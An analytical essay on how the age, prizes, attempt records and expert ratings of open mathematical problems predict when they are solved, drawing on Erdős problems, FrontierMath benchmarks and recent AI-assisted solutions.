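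The close fit to a constant rate is a little surprising, since a mixture of problems that are solved quickly and slowly should have a falling hazard rate. Perhaps the quickly solved problems never reached Wikipedia. Growth in the profession could also have hidden the decline by raising the rate as the conjectures aged. However, Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may hardly have changed. There may also be too few very old conjectures for a decline to show.

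### Forecasts that depend on age

Under a constant hazard rate, a conjecture's age is irrelevant to its future. Other forecasting rules make age the only thing that matters.

Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, compares the constant rate with the "Doomsday argument". Under that argument, if you come across something at a random moment of its lifespan and it has already lasted t years, it has a 75% chance of lasting at least another t/3 years. An 87-year-old conjecture therefore has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another 29 years. A constant rate of 1% a year gives almost the same chance (0.99^29, or just under 75%). The gap widens for older conjectures. The Doomsday argument gives a 300-year-old conjecture a 75% chance of lasting at least another century, while the constant rate gives it 37%.

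Lipton says the conflict starts at 43 years if the hazard rate is 2%, a figure he takes from Hisano and Sornette's second curve. But that 2% is the growth rate of new conjectures, and Hisano and Sornette never present it as the rate at which conjectures are solved.

Lipton's extreme example of a long-open conjecture is the honeycomb conjecture, which dates from 36 BCE at the latest and which Thomas Hales proved in 1999. If it had a constant 1% chance of being resolved each year, the chance of it staying open that long would be less than one in 600 million. It presumably lasted so long because hardly anyone worked on it for most of those two thousand years.

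Laplace's rule of succession also bases its forecast on age. It starts by treating every possible annual chance of success as equally likely, then updates by Bayes' rule. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule, with each year counted as one trial, a 20-year-old conjecture has a 19% chance of being resolved within five years, and a 150-year-old one has a 3% chance. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* removes the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit. The chance that a conjecture open for T years stays open for t more is then 1/(1 + t/T). When t = T/3, this is 75%, the same as in the Doomsday argument.

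The forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test of Laplace's rule by publishing conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022, with each one's probability of being solved by 2027 and by 2032 (*Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, 2022). *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2023) gives forecasts for all 206 conjectures together. The table compares these combined forecasts with the average number of solutions that the two constant rates would produce on the same list.

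| Years from November 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% interval (Sempere) | Constant 1% a year (Hisano and Sornette) | Half-life of 117 years (Bergal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11–24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 23–40 | 20 | 12 |

Over three years, chance variation would blur these differences, but over ten years the count should at least distinguish Laplace's rule from the 117-year half-life. Choosing the list in advance also stops anyone from adding a conjecture because it has just been solved. Sempere specifies that conjectures already solved by November 2022 should be removed from the list rather than counted as successes.

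The three-year period ended in November 2025, and there seems to be no published tally for it. At least four well-known conjectures have since been resolved, fully or in part. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, list Sendov's conjecture, the Beck–Fiala conjecture and the cycle double cover conjecture among problems resolved in 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case may still be true. Four solutions in a year would be close to the average of three or four that Laplace's rule predicts for Sempere's list, and about twice what a 1% rate predicts. But these four are examples that attracted attention, and a full tally would have to check all 206 conjectures and decide how to treat partial answers.

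The result will be hard to interpret even then, because AI systems became much better at mathematics during the forecast period and may have affected many conjectures at once. If the total is far above 24 in 2027, Laplace's rule may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been accurate until conditions changed. Breaking the tally down by age would help, because Laplace's rule predicts that 20-year-old conjectures will be resolved about six times as often as 150-year-old ones, while a constant rate predicts no difference.

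### Problems missing from the lists

All of these studies use lists of conjectures that people remember. Hisano and Sornette suspect that conjectures solved within a few years or decades are severely under-represented, because a conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting attempts to solve it or by playing a distinctive part in the history of mathematics. Questions answered within a year are often published as lemmas and never recorded as conjectures.

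This omission can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that conjectures have a hazard rate of 5% a year for their first twenty years and 1% a year afterwards. Half of all conjectures are then resolved within 14 years. But if an encyclopedia lists only the 37% still open after 20 years, half of those listed remain open 89 years after being posed. A historian who used the encyclopedia would overestimate the typical wait by a factor of six.

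Statisticians can correct for this by counting each conjecture only from the year it joined the list, if they know that year. None of the three Wikipedia studies made this correction.

Fame can distort the estimate in either direction. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were. She adds that hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the waits for a solution look longer. She does not estimate how large either effect is.

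Sempere's selection introduced further biases. He left out conjectures that had neither a full Wikipedia article nor a long enough section in another one, because their dates and outcomes would have been too hard to trace. He also skipped many conjectures about prime numbers and approximated some dates.

Missing dates are a bigger problem in larger collections. Yao and colleagues gathered 12,151 records of research problems, 93% of them in mathematics, from 62 sources such as workshop lists and online databases. They know when the problem was posed for only 3,389 records, or 28%. The years run from 1611 to 2026, but slightly more than half of the dated problems (1,747) were posed in 2010 or later, and only 91 were posed before 1950.

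The dated records are probably not typical of the rest. A problem with a name and a history is easier to date than one from the discussion at the end of a workshop, and it has probably also attracted more work. A survival curve based on the 28% of records with dates would share this bias. The collection also includes duplicates, and Yao and colleagues did not assess the status of 46% of the records, so it isn't always clear which problems are still open.

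### The Erdős problems since 2024

Bloom's collection of Erdős problems, which includes many obscure ones, gives a more recent test of the old rates. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, an average of 5.6 a month. For later months, *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts changes to existing problems separately from problems that Bloom added with their solutions.

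Converting the changes to a rate requires the number of open problems. *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, reports 589 problems in April 2024, 159 of them solved, which leaves 430 open. The source is informal, but the figure is plausible. By September 2025 the number of open problems had risen to 640. The table's last column divides the yearly number of changes by a rough average of the number of open problems in each period.

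| Period | Problems newly marked as solved | Changes per month | Approximate share of open problems per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 | 5.6 | 12% |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 80 | 20 | 35% |
| February to September 2026 | 91 | 11.4 | 21% |

All of these rates are far above 1% a year. Erdős died in 1996, so his problems were at least 27 years old at the start of 2024. Under Laplace's rule, each would have had at most a 1/29 (3.4%) chance of being solved in the following year, and the expected number of solutions in the first period would have been about 30 at most. Some of the 111 changes recorded the discovery or checking of an older proof, but nearly three-quarters would have to be of this kind for the rest to agree with Laplace's rule.

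The collection therefore seems to have contained many old problems that people had already solved, or could solve once they looked at them. AI is unlikely to explain the 12% rate, which comes mostly from a time when AI systems could contribute little to research mathematics. A more probable explanation is that Bloom's site drew attention to problems that had received little for decades.

The drop in the number of open problems understates this activity, because Bloom kept adding problems. Between Sawhney and Sellke's count in October 2025 and Quanta Magazine's in August 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 145, to 565, while the number of open ones fell by only 33, to 652. On 2 February 2026, 685 problems were open, the same number as at the end of October, according to a message in the Lean community's chat archive, although contributors had marked about 50 problems as solved in the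 preceding three months.

Between September 2025 and 17 October 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 224, to 576, and the number still open rose by five.

Over the twelve months from October 2025, the rate averaged about 14 status changes a month, two and a half times the earlier figure. AI systems contributed to many of the solutions. Bloom had also added a comment function in August 2025, and a community soon formed around it. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates with publicly available AI models had produced most of the new results up to the spring of 2026. More people were working on the problems, and they had more powerful tools, but the status changes don't show how much each factor contributed.

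The rate has also fallen since January, even though developers have released stronger models. This could be the selection effect described earlier, in which the easiest problems are solved first. Effort may also have fallen. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them. Terence Tao has stepped away from the community. The recorded dates may also add noise, since they show when someone updated the database, not when someone found a proof. Contributors marked 28 problems as solved in October 2025, three in November and 21 in December, and it seems unlikely that progress was that uneven.

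### Old and new problems in recent papers

In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) looked beyond Erdős problems to all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used a language model to check each paper for its use of AI, and found 1,712 whose authors said that AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution, such as helping to construct a proof. The share of such papers rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August.

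These papers contained 717 records of named open problems. The model classed 510 as fully resolved (329 proofs and 181 disproofs), 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

Of the 717 records, 329 included the year the problem was posed. Among these problems, 92 were posed before 2000, including 68 before 1990, and 36 were posed in 2026. Researchers who use AI are therefore working on some old problems as well as new ones.

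Jin and colleagues stress that the classifications rest on what authors wrote and that nobody independently verified the claimed solutions. The oldest entry in their list of the 50 oldest problems reported as resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so it was not an open problem in 2026. The sum-product conjecture, on how slowly a set's sums and products can both grow, appears twice in the list because two papers disproved versions of it. The 510 records are claims in papers, and the number of distinct open problems that AI helped to solve must be smaller.

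Even if every record were correct, the survey could not show whether old problems are harder than new ones. That would require knowing how many problems of each age people tried to solve with AI. Suppose all 92 problems from before 2000 and all 36 from 2026 were solved. If researchers had tried 1,000 old problems and 200 new ones, the success rates would be 9% and 18%, and the old problems would look harder. If they had tried 200 old and 1,000 new, the rates would be 46% and 4%, and the old problems would look much easier.

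The survey misses most failed attempts, because a mathematician who spends a week with an AI system and gets nowhere usually has no paper to post. Its 510 out of 717 is therefore not a success rate of 71%. The choice of problems is also uneven. Combinatorics has the most records, and 14 of the 50 oldest problems reported as resolved are connected with Erdős, whose problems are easy to find on Bloom's site.

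A large collection such as OpenFrontiers could help estimate how many open problems of each age exist, but not how many of them people have tried to solve. To compare old and new problems fairly, an experimenter would have to choose problems with known dates in advance, give the same system the same time on each, and report every failure.

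## Prizes, attempt records and expert-rated tiers

Mathematicians seldom judge a problem's difficulty by its age alone. They also consider who has worked on it, what those people proved, whether anyone offered money for a solution, and what specialists think of it. The test of such evidence is how well it predicted which problems people or machines later solved, but few collections of problems are detailed enough for this.

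### Erdős's prizes

Erdős set each prize by the problem's importance, its difficulty or both, as Adamczewski and Bloom note. This makes the prizes awkward to use as a scale of difficulty. He could have offered $500 for a very important problem that he expected to take moderate effort, and the same for a minor one that he expected no one to solve. He also made his offers over several decades, as the dollar lost value.

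A problem with a modest prize could still take decades to solve. The Ramsey number r(4,t) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either four who all know one another or t who are all strangers. UC San Diego Today's *The Math Problem That Took Nearly a Century to Solve* reports that Erdős offered $250 for a conjecture about this number. Jacques Verstraete, who settled it with Sam Mattheus in 2023, said that many people had thought about the problem and that it had been open for over 90 years. Erdős's largest prizes were thousands of dollars, so a difficulty ranking based on prize amounts would have placed this problem well down the list.

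No one seems to have published a comparison of solve rates for problems with and without prizes. A simple tally would be hard to interpret, because a prize can raise a problem's hazard rate by attracting more people. Suppose a prize problem is five times as hard as an ordinary one, so that λ, the success rate per person-year, is a fifth as large, but the money and fame attract ten times as many people. The prize problem is then twice as likely to be solved in a given year, so it would look easier in the tally.

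Bloom's own ranking overlaps only partly with Erdős's prizes. His list of the 68 problems he considers most difficult and interesting includes many with large prizes and many with none, and it leaves out some open problems with large prizes. Part of the difference is taste, since he admits a heavy bias towards his favourite topics. Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026.

### What attempts leave behind

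Partial results are the most informative public evidence of attempts on a problem. Problem 1 in Bloom's collection has a long record of them. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two up to 2^(n−1) have this property, so N can be as small as 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, however large n is.

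Erdős and Moser proved that N must be at least a constant times 2^n/√n, which falls short of the conjectured bound by a factor of √n. Bohman constructed sets with N no larger than about 0.22 × 2^n, which is consistent with the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fixed fraction of 2^n, there are sets with N below it.

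Someone studying this record in 2025 could measure the gap between the two bounds but couldn't know which bound was closer to the truth. Any attempt to prove a false statement will fail, however easy the statement is to disprove, so the failed attempts to prove Erdős's conjecture were hardly any evidence of how hard it was to find a counterexample. Only attempts like Bohman's to build sets with a smaller N provided such evidence.

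Many attempts produce no partial result and no paper. In 2019 Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that they could not prove it at the time or in several later attempts. A reader of the literature would have found the 2019 paper but no record of the later attempts. Mathematicians have little reason to write up such failures, since failed attempts are hard to publish and a half-working idea may be worth saving for another try.

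The record of AI attempts has the same gap. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." Until June 2026, Epoch AI displayed failed AI attempts on the pages of its collection of open problems. It now updates those pages only for solutions and notable partial progress.

Question-and-answer sites record attention automatically, so Nie and colleagues could filter their Stack Exchange questions by age, views and votes. But someone who works on a question for a week and gives up adds one view, the same as someone who closes the page after five seconds. Votes measure whether readers like a question, so the filter selected mainly for interest. Of the 500 questions left after further filtering, the best model tested gave answers to about 15% that passed automated screening, and human reviewers confirmed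 that some of those answers were correct. Testing whether age, views or votes predict difficulty would require comparing them between the questions that models answered correctly and the rest, with a person checking every answer.

### Asking mathematicians who tried

A more direct approach is to ask people who know a problem how many others have tried it. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark it introduced in early 2026. The benchmark began with 14 unsolved problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Each solution is something a computer program can check, such as a polynomial with a certain property or an algorithm that produces a certain kind of network.

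Contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted their problem. The answers for the first 14 problems ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also guessed how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many contributors warned that these time estimates might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI argues that they are at least slightly informative because they vary so widely.

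The contributors expected the right person to have an even chance of solving any of these 14 problems within ten years, even though several people had seriously tried each one and failed. Their guesses deserve limited trust, but they know the problems well. If they were even roughly right, none of the 14 was beyond human reach, and a record of serious failures doesn't mean that a problem is too hard for humans.

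Some of the problems may have no solution in the required form, because the object doesn't exist or is too large for the program to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* puts the share of such problems at very likely 10% or more and "probably (hopefully)" below 40%. The share rises as people solve the other problems. If 10 of 50 problems are unsolvable and solvers finish 20 of the other 40, a third of the problems still open are unsolvable. Failure to solve the last few problems would then be poor evidence that they were hard.

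### Comparing the estimates with the solutions

Two of the solved problems have public survey answers. One is Brian's hypergraph problem, whose answers appear in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. The other, in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, asks for a polynomial whose Galois group (the group of symmetries among its solutions) is the Mathieu group M23. M23 was the last of the "sporadic" groups, a short list of exceptional cases in algebra, with no known polynomial of this kind. A third problem, in Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂*, asks for an explicit description of a much larger symmetry group. Its page has an importance rating but no survey answers.

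| | Hypergraphs | Galois group of ℚ₂ | Polynomial for M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated importance | Moderately interesting | Solid result | Major advance |
| Mathematicians highly familiar with it | About 10 | Not given | About 100 |
| Mathematicians who made serious attempts | 5–10 | Not given | 5–10 |
| Guess at the time an expert would need | 1–3 months | Not given | 3–12 months |
| First solution | GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Mathematicians working with AI, by August 2026 |

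The hypergraph problem and the M23 problem had the same number of serious attempts, so the count did not distinguish them. That number amounted to most of the people who knew the hypergraph problem well, but at most a tenth of those who knew the M23 problem well. The guesses about time were more informative, since the problem with the shorter guess was solved first.

The three problems were also solved in order of their importance ratings, from lowest to highest. This is weak evidence, because that order would occur by chance one time in six. It is also not surprising that the first problem solved was in the lowest class. According to the anonymous blog extrasmall0, that class held four of the 15 problems then in the benchmark, so a random choice would have landed there 27% of the time. A proper test would compare the survey answers with the outcome for every problem, including the unsolved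 ones.

The answers for the hypergraph problem are also hard to reconcile. Suppose five people each worked on it independently for one month, and each was as capable as the expert in the estimate. If such a person needs three months for an even chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 2^(−5/3), or 31%. With ten people it is 2^(−10/3), or 10%. If an even chance takes only one month, these figures fall to 3% and 0.1%. So either the time estimate was too optimistic, or the real attempts were shorter, overlapped or came from people less suited to the problem. Asking contributors for the total person-months spent on a problem would at least show which of these explanations was plausible.

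AI systems went from failing on the hypergraph problem to solving it often within about one generation of models. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Epoch AI gave six other models four attempts each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 failed in all twelve of their attempts. The newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in five of twelve. The number of mathematicians who had tried the problem was the same for both groups of models, so it could not have predicted this change.

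A fourth solution shows how much the time needed to solve a problem can depend on the tools used. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and nobody had found one with 668 rows. Epoch AI added this problem in February 2026 and provisionally marked it as solved by AI in August, after Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, credited a solution to three people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, quotes Alpöge describing the work as "weekend fun". The work also filled every other gap in the known sizes up to 2,000. We can't infer from this how long the three people would have needed without Claude, but it is a reason not to treat an estimate of expert time as a fixed property of the problem.

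Contributors may also misjudge why a problem has stayed open. The question about ℚ₂ goes back to 1982. David Roe, who proposed it for the benchmark, reportedly suggested that the main difficulty was that the answer would probably be messy. People may avoid such a problem for forty years because the work looks unpleasant, in which case its age is mainly evidence of their reluctance.

### Ratings that change after a solution

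When GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI said the result matched Brian's earlier rating. He had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions. About four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. In March 2026, it had removed another problem, for which an AI system had produced a solution, after deciding that no solution would be worth publishing on its own.

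There may be good reasons for both decisions. The benchmark's lowest class now requires a problem to be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams to have worked on it. The hypergraph conjecture dates from 2019, so it is too recent to qualify, however hard it was. Still, if people lower a problem's rating after a machine solves it, the highly rated problems will appear to be beyond machines because the solved ones keep leaving the list. Epoch AI tries to limit this effect by choosing the lower class when a problem could fit more than one. An experimenter can avoid it altogether by fixing the ratings before the test and reporting results by those ratings.

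The benchmark's three editors disagree somewhat about what open status implies. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik calls open status a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty. Bloom more cautiously hopes that serious study by others means the problems are at least somewhat difficult, and adds that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until someone found a surprisingly simple proof. Daniel Litt thinks progress on the benchmark will be much easier to understand in retrospect. Romik's claim is more plausible for this benchmark than for open problems in general because its editors looked for problems that had resisted serious attempts, but Bloom's caution still applies.

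Bloom also suggests that experts misjudge difficulty because mathematicians specialise so heavily that gaps remain between fields. AI systems have been good at filling these gaps by connecting existing ideas. He cites Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, which an AI system disproved using deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory. Many failed attempts by people in one field may therefore be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

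AI makes this kind of error more visible, because a system trained on the literature of every field can try combinations that few people would. In his lecture, Tao asked how far AI solutions depend on earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum, from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and say it can be hard to tell where a solution belongs. If mathematicians can't easily judge how new an idea is when they have the proof in front of them, they can hardly be expected to judge in advance whether a problem needs a new idea. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) acknowledges that only analysis of the solutions will show which of its problems required new theory.

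The M23 problem is harder to interpret. In June 2026, a post on Tao's blog, *Third SAIR competition*, called it "a notorious open problem" and said it was likely to be quite difficult. The competition covered related, easier questions instead. A team of mathematicians working with AI solved the problem within about two months. That doesn't show that Tao was wrong, since people can solve quite difficult problems, and the survey's guess was that an expert would need 3–12 months. We also don't know how long the team would have needed without AI. Epoch AI quotes a team member as saying that it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions.

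Romik expected AI to produce at least one dramatic new result within a year, and expected any breakthroughs to have fairly short proofs and to be mostly counterexamples or rare objects. The Hadamard matrix, which came within weeks, is a rare object. But most of the benchmark's problems call for objects of this kind, so its results can't show whether AI systems are worse at proving general statements.

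### Rating problems that already have answers

The older part of FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4, consists mostly of private problems whose answers the test's designers already know. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the problems range from advanced undergraduate and Olympiad-style questions to contemporary research mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest. OpenAI funded the creation of these tiers.

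When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 the designers released a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. With a wrong answer key, correct answers would have been marked wrong in 2025. But if 42% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had errors, 29 were sound. A score of 5% on the original set is two or three solutions, and even if all of them came from the 29 sound problems, the success rate on those was only about 10%. The corrections therefore can't explain most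 of the rise.

Experts placed these problems in the top tier because they were hard for people. Epoch AI described the hardest questions that AI was solving at the end of 2025 as designed for only top human experts to solve. That description could be accurate without predicting how long AI would take to solve the problems. AI systems went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in 14 months. Because each problem had a known answer, they could do this without exceeding what human experts can do.

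First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, also uses problems that people have solved. Its contributors submit questions from their own research for which they have short proofs that they have never published or put online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 resulting submissions without knowing their source, and each submission had two or three referees. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

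Referees judge a proof by a different standard from formal verification. They could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed argument, and they considered more than whether it was correct. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey co-written by Tao, note that First Proof assesses correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The 7 out of 10 also combines the results of four systems, so any one system may not have solved all seven.

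A First Proof problem has almost no public history, since it may be only months old and nobody outside the contributor's circle has tried it. Its difficulty is still better known than that of most Erdős problems, because at least one person has solved it and the proof is short. But because a person has already solved each problem, First Proof can't supply problems that are too hard for humans to solve.

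### Importance mistaken for difficulty

The four classes in FrontierMath: Open Problems rate how important a solution would be. The highest class, "breakthrough", is for results that the typical mathematician would want to know about even if they came from another field. This definition doesn't require the proof to be hard, but Epoch AI and Romik have both described the classes in terms of difficulty. Epoch AI wrote of failing to solve all the problems "at a given difficulty level" when it explained how to read results by class, and Romik referred to the benchmark's "highest difficulty classification".

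Importance and difficulty tend to go together. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared pairs of theorems from the same subfield in Mathlib, the main library of formal proofs in Lean. In each pair, Mathlib's contributors had marked one theorem as a main result of its file and left the other unmarked. The marked theorem had the longer proof relative to its statement in 68.5% of pairs and rested on a taller tree of earlier results in 72.5%, where chance would give 50%. If a long proof with many prerequisites is a rough sign of difficulty, then hard theorems are more likely to be valued, but there are many exceptions.

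Gangloff also asked a language model to rate the theorems. Its ratings predicted which theorems appear on curated lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems, better than the measured features did, even with the proof in view. He attributes this to the model having learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. A theorem's statement and proof don't show whether it belongs to the canon.

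People probably rely more on reputation when they judge an open problem, because it has no proof to measure. That reputation can depend on age alone. Adamczewski and Bloom say that Erdős's problem about subset sums had special historic significance because it was probably his oldest problem still open. It would have had that significance even if a counterexample had needed only a week's work that nobody had thought to do. An experimenter who wants the hardest problems should therefore ask specialists how much work they would expect a solution to take, separately from how much they would value it.

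## Old problems that turned out to be solved, misstated or barely tried

Between October 2025 and January 2026, AI systems produced answers to a number of Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Several of these problems were decades old. Their age usually had one of three explanations: someone had already published a solution, Erdős had written down an easier question than he probably meant, or there was no evidence that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem. People had taken the age of these problems as a sign that they were hard.

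### Ten solutions already in print

As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". In 2025 he tried #339 on ChatGPT, and "it just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 every problem listed as open. They provided a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told the model to search for a solution even though the problem was marked open.

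The collection by Bubeck and colleagues describes how GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open and notable partial progress on ten more. About 700 problems were listed as open at the time, so at least one in seventy of those listings was wrong.

These papers were easy to miss. Erdős and Graham posed #339 in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper. A 1984 paper settles #515, a question about integrals along a path in the complex plane, with a more general theorem in different vocabulary, and it mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Christian Pommerenke settled #1043 in a side comment between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper doesn't mention the comment. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

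These finds also correct the problems' ages. Erdős and two co-authors posed #1043 in 1958, so in 2025 it appeared to have been open for 67 years, but Pommerenke had solved it after three. Problem #515 appeared to have been open for 64 years but was solved after 23. A survival curve based on the site's labels would have counted both as very long waits, although the wait for #1043 was among the shortest.

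In October 2025 Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. He later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", he told Fortune (2025). Weil had treated a record of what one mathematician had read as evidence that the problems had gone unsolved for decades.

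Bloom, Terence Tao and others soon began to report failed searches too, in which language models had found no earlier solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution, soft because a search can miss a paper. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled #1089, though the paper's author had not realised it.

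A language model can also repeat a published proof without citing it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about an unpublished question of their own on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question from scratch, it named Alon's paper. An apparently new AI proof of an old problem may therefore come from an earlier paper that nobody has yet recognised as its source.

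### Two versions of #124

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, the start-up Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, had proved Erdős Problem #124 on its own. Reports described the problem as open for nearly 30 years.

#124 has two versions, both about sums of powers. Both start with several bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of all the bases' powers, with no entry used twice.

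In the easier version the list includes the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. With bases 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. A known result called Brown's criterion then gives the answer. If a list starts with 1 and each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, every positive whole number is a sum of entries. In the example, 3 is at most 1 + 3, 4 is at most 1 + 6, and 7 is at most 1 + 10. To see that this continues, take any entry x greater than 1. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts over all the bases gives

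sum of earlier entries ≥ (x − 1) × [sum of 1/(d − 1)] ≥ x − 1

and this is exactly what the criterion requires.

The harder version leaves out the 1s, or more generally all powers with exponents below a chosen value, and requires the bases to have no common factor. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list now begins with 3, so the criterion fails at the first entry and the short proof no longer works.

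In a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom traced the harder version to a 1996 paper by Erdős, Burr, Graham and Li. He said Erdős posed the easier version by himself in two "reasonably obscure" problem collections from 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant to ask the harder question and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version.

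Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, correctly translated the conjecture on Bloom's site into Lean. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, he believed that his Lean statement faithfully captured, and even strengthened, that conjecture. Aristotle found and formalised a proof within hours, but Lean could not check whether this was the question Erdős meant to ask.

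The problem's age was also misleading because, as Bloom said, "open for 30 years" did not mean anyone had seriously tried to solve it in that time. He had only copied it onto the site and moved on. He invited people to judge the difficulty for themselves by reading a very short account of the proof, which a user called tsaf posted in the site's discussion thread for #124. Bloom put the problem at the level of a mathematics competition and said he wouldn't be surprised if it had already appeared in one, in which case it might have been in Aristotle's training data.

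### A Christmas proof and an exam question

Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price spent December 2025 putting batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that the model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Telling a language model that a problem is open can evidently make it perform worse, much as a problem's reputation might discourage a person. Some AI failures on open problems may therefore be due to the wording of the prompt.

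On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem #333, a question about sums of sets of integers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had on its own solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. It was the second time this had happened to Barreto, who called it "gut-wrenching" and asked the site's members to search the literature harder.

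Erdős's own solution had been in print for 48 years, but the curator of a site devoted to his problems had missed it, as had two people keen to establish that their own solution was new. #333 is not among the ten problems that Sawhney and Sellke reported in October, so GPT-5 had missed it too. A single failed search, even by a capable model, evidently doesn't show that a problem is open.

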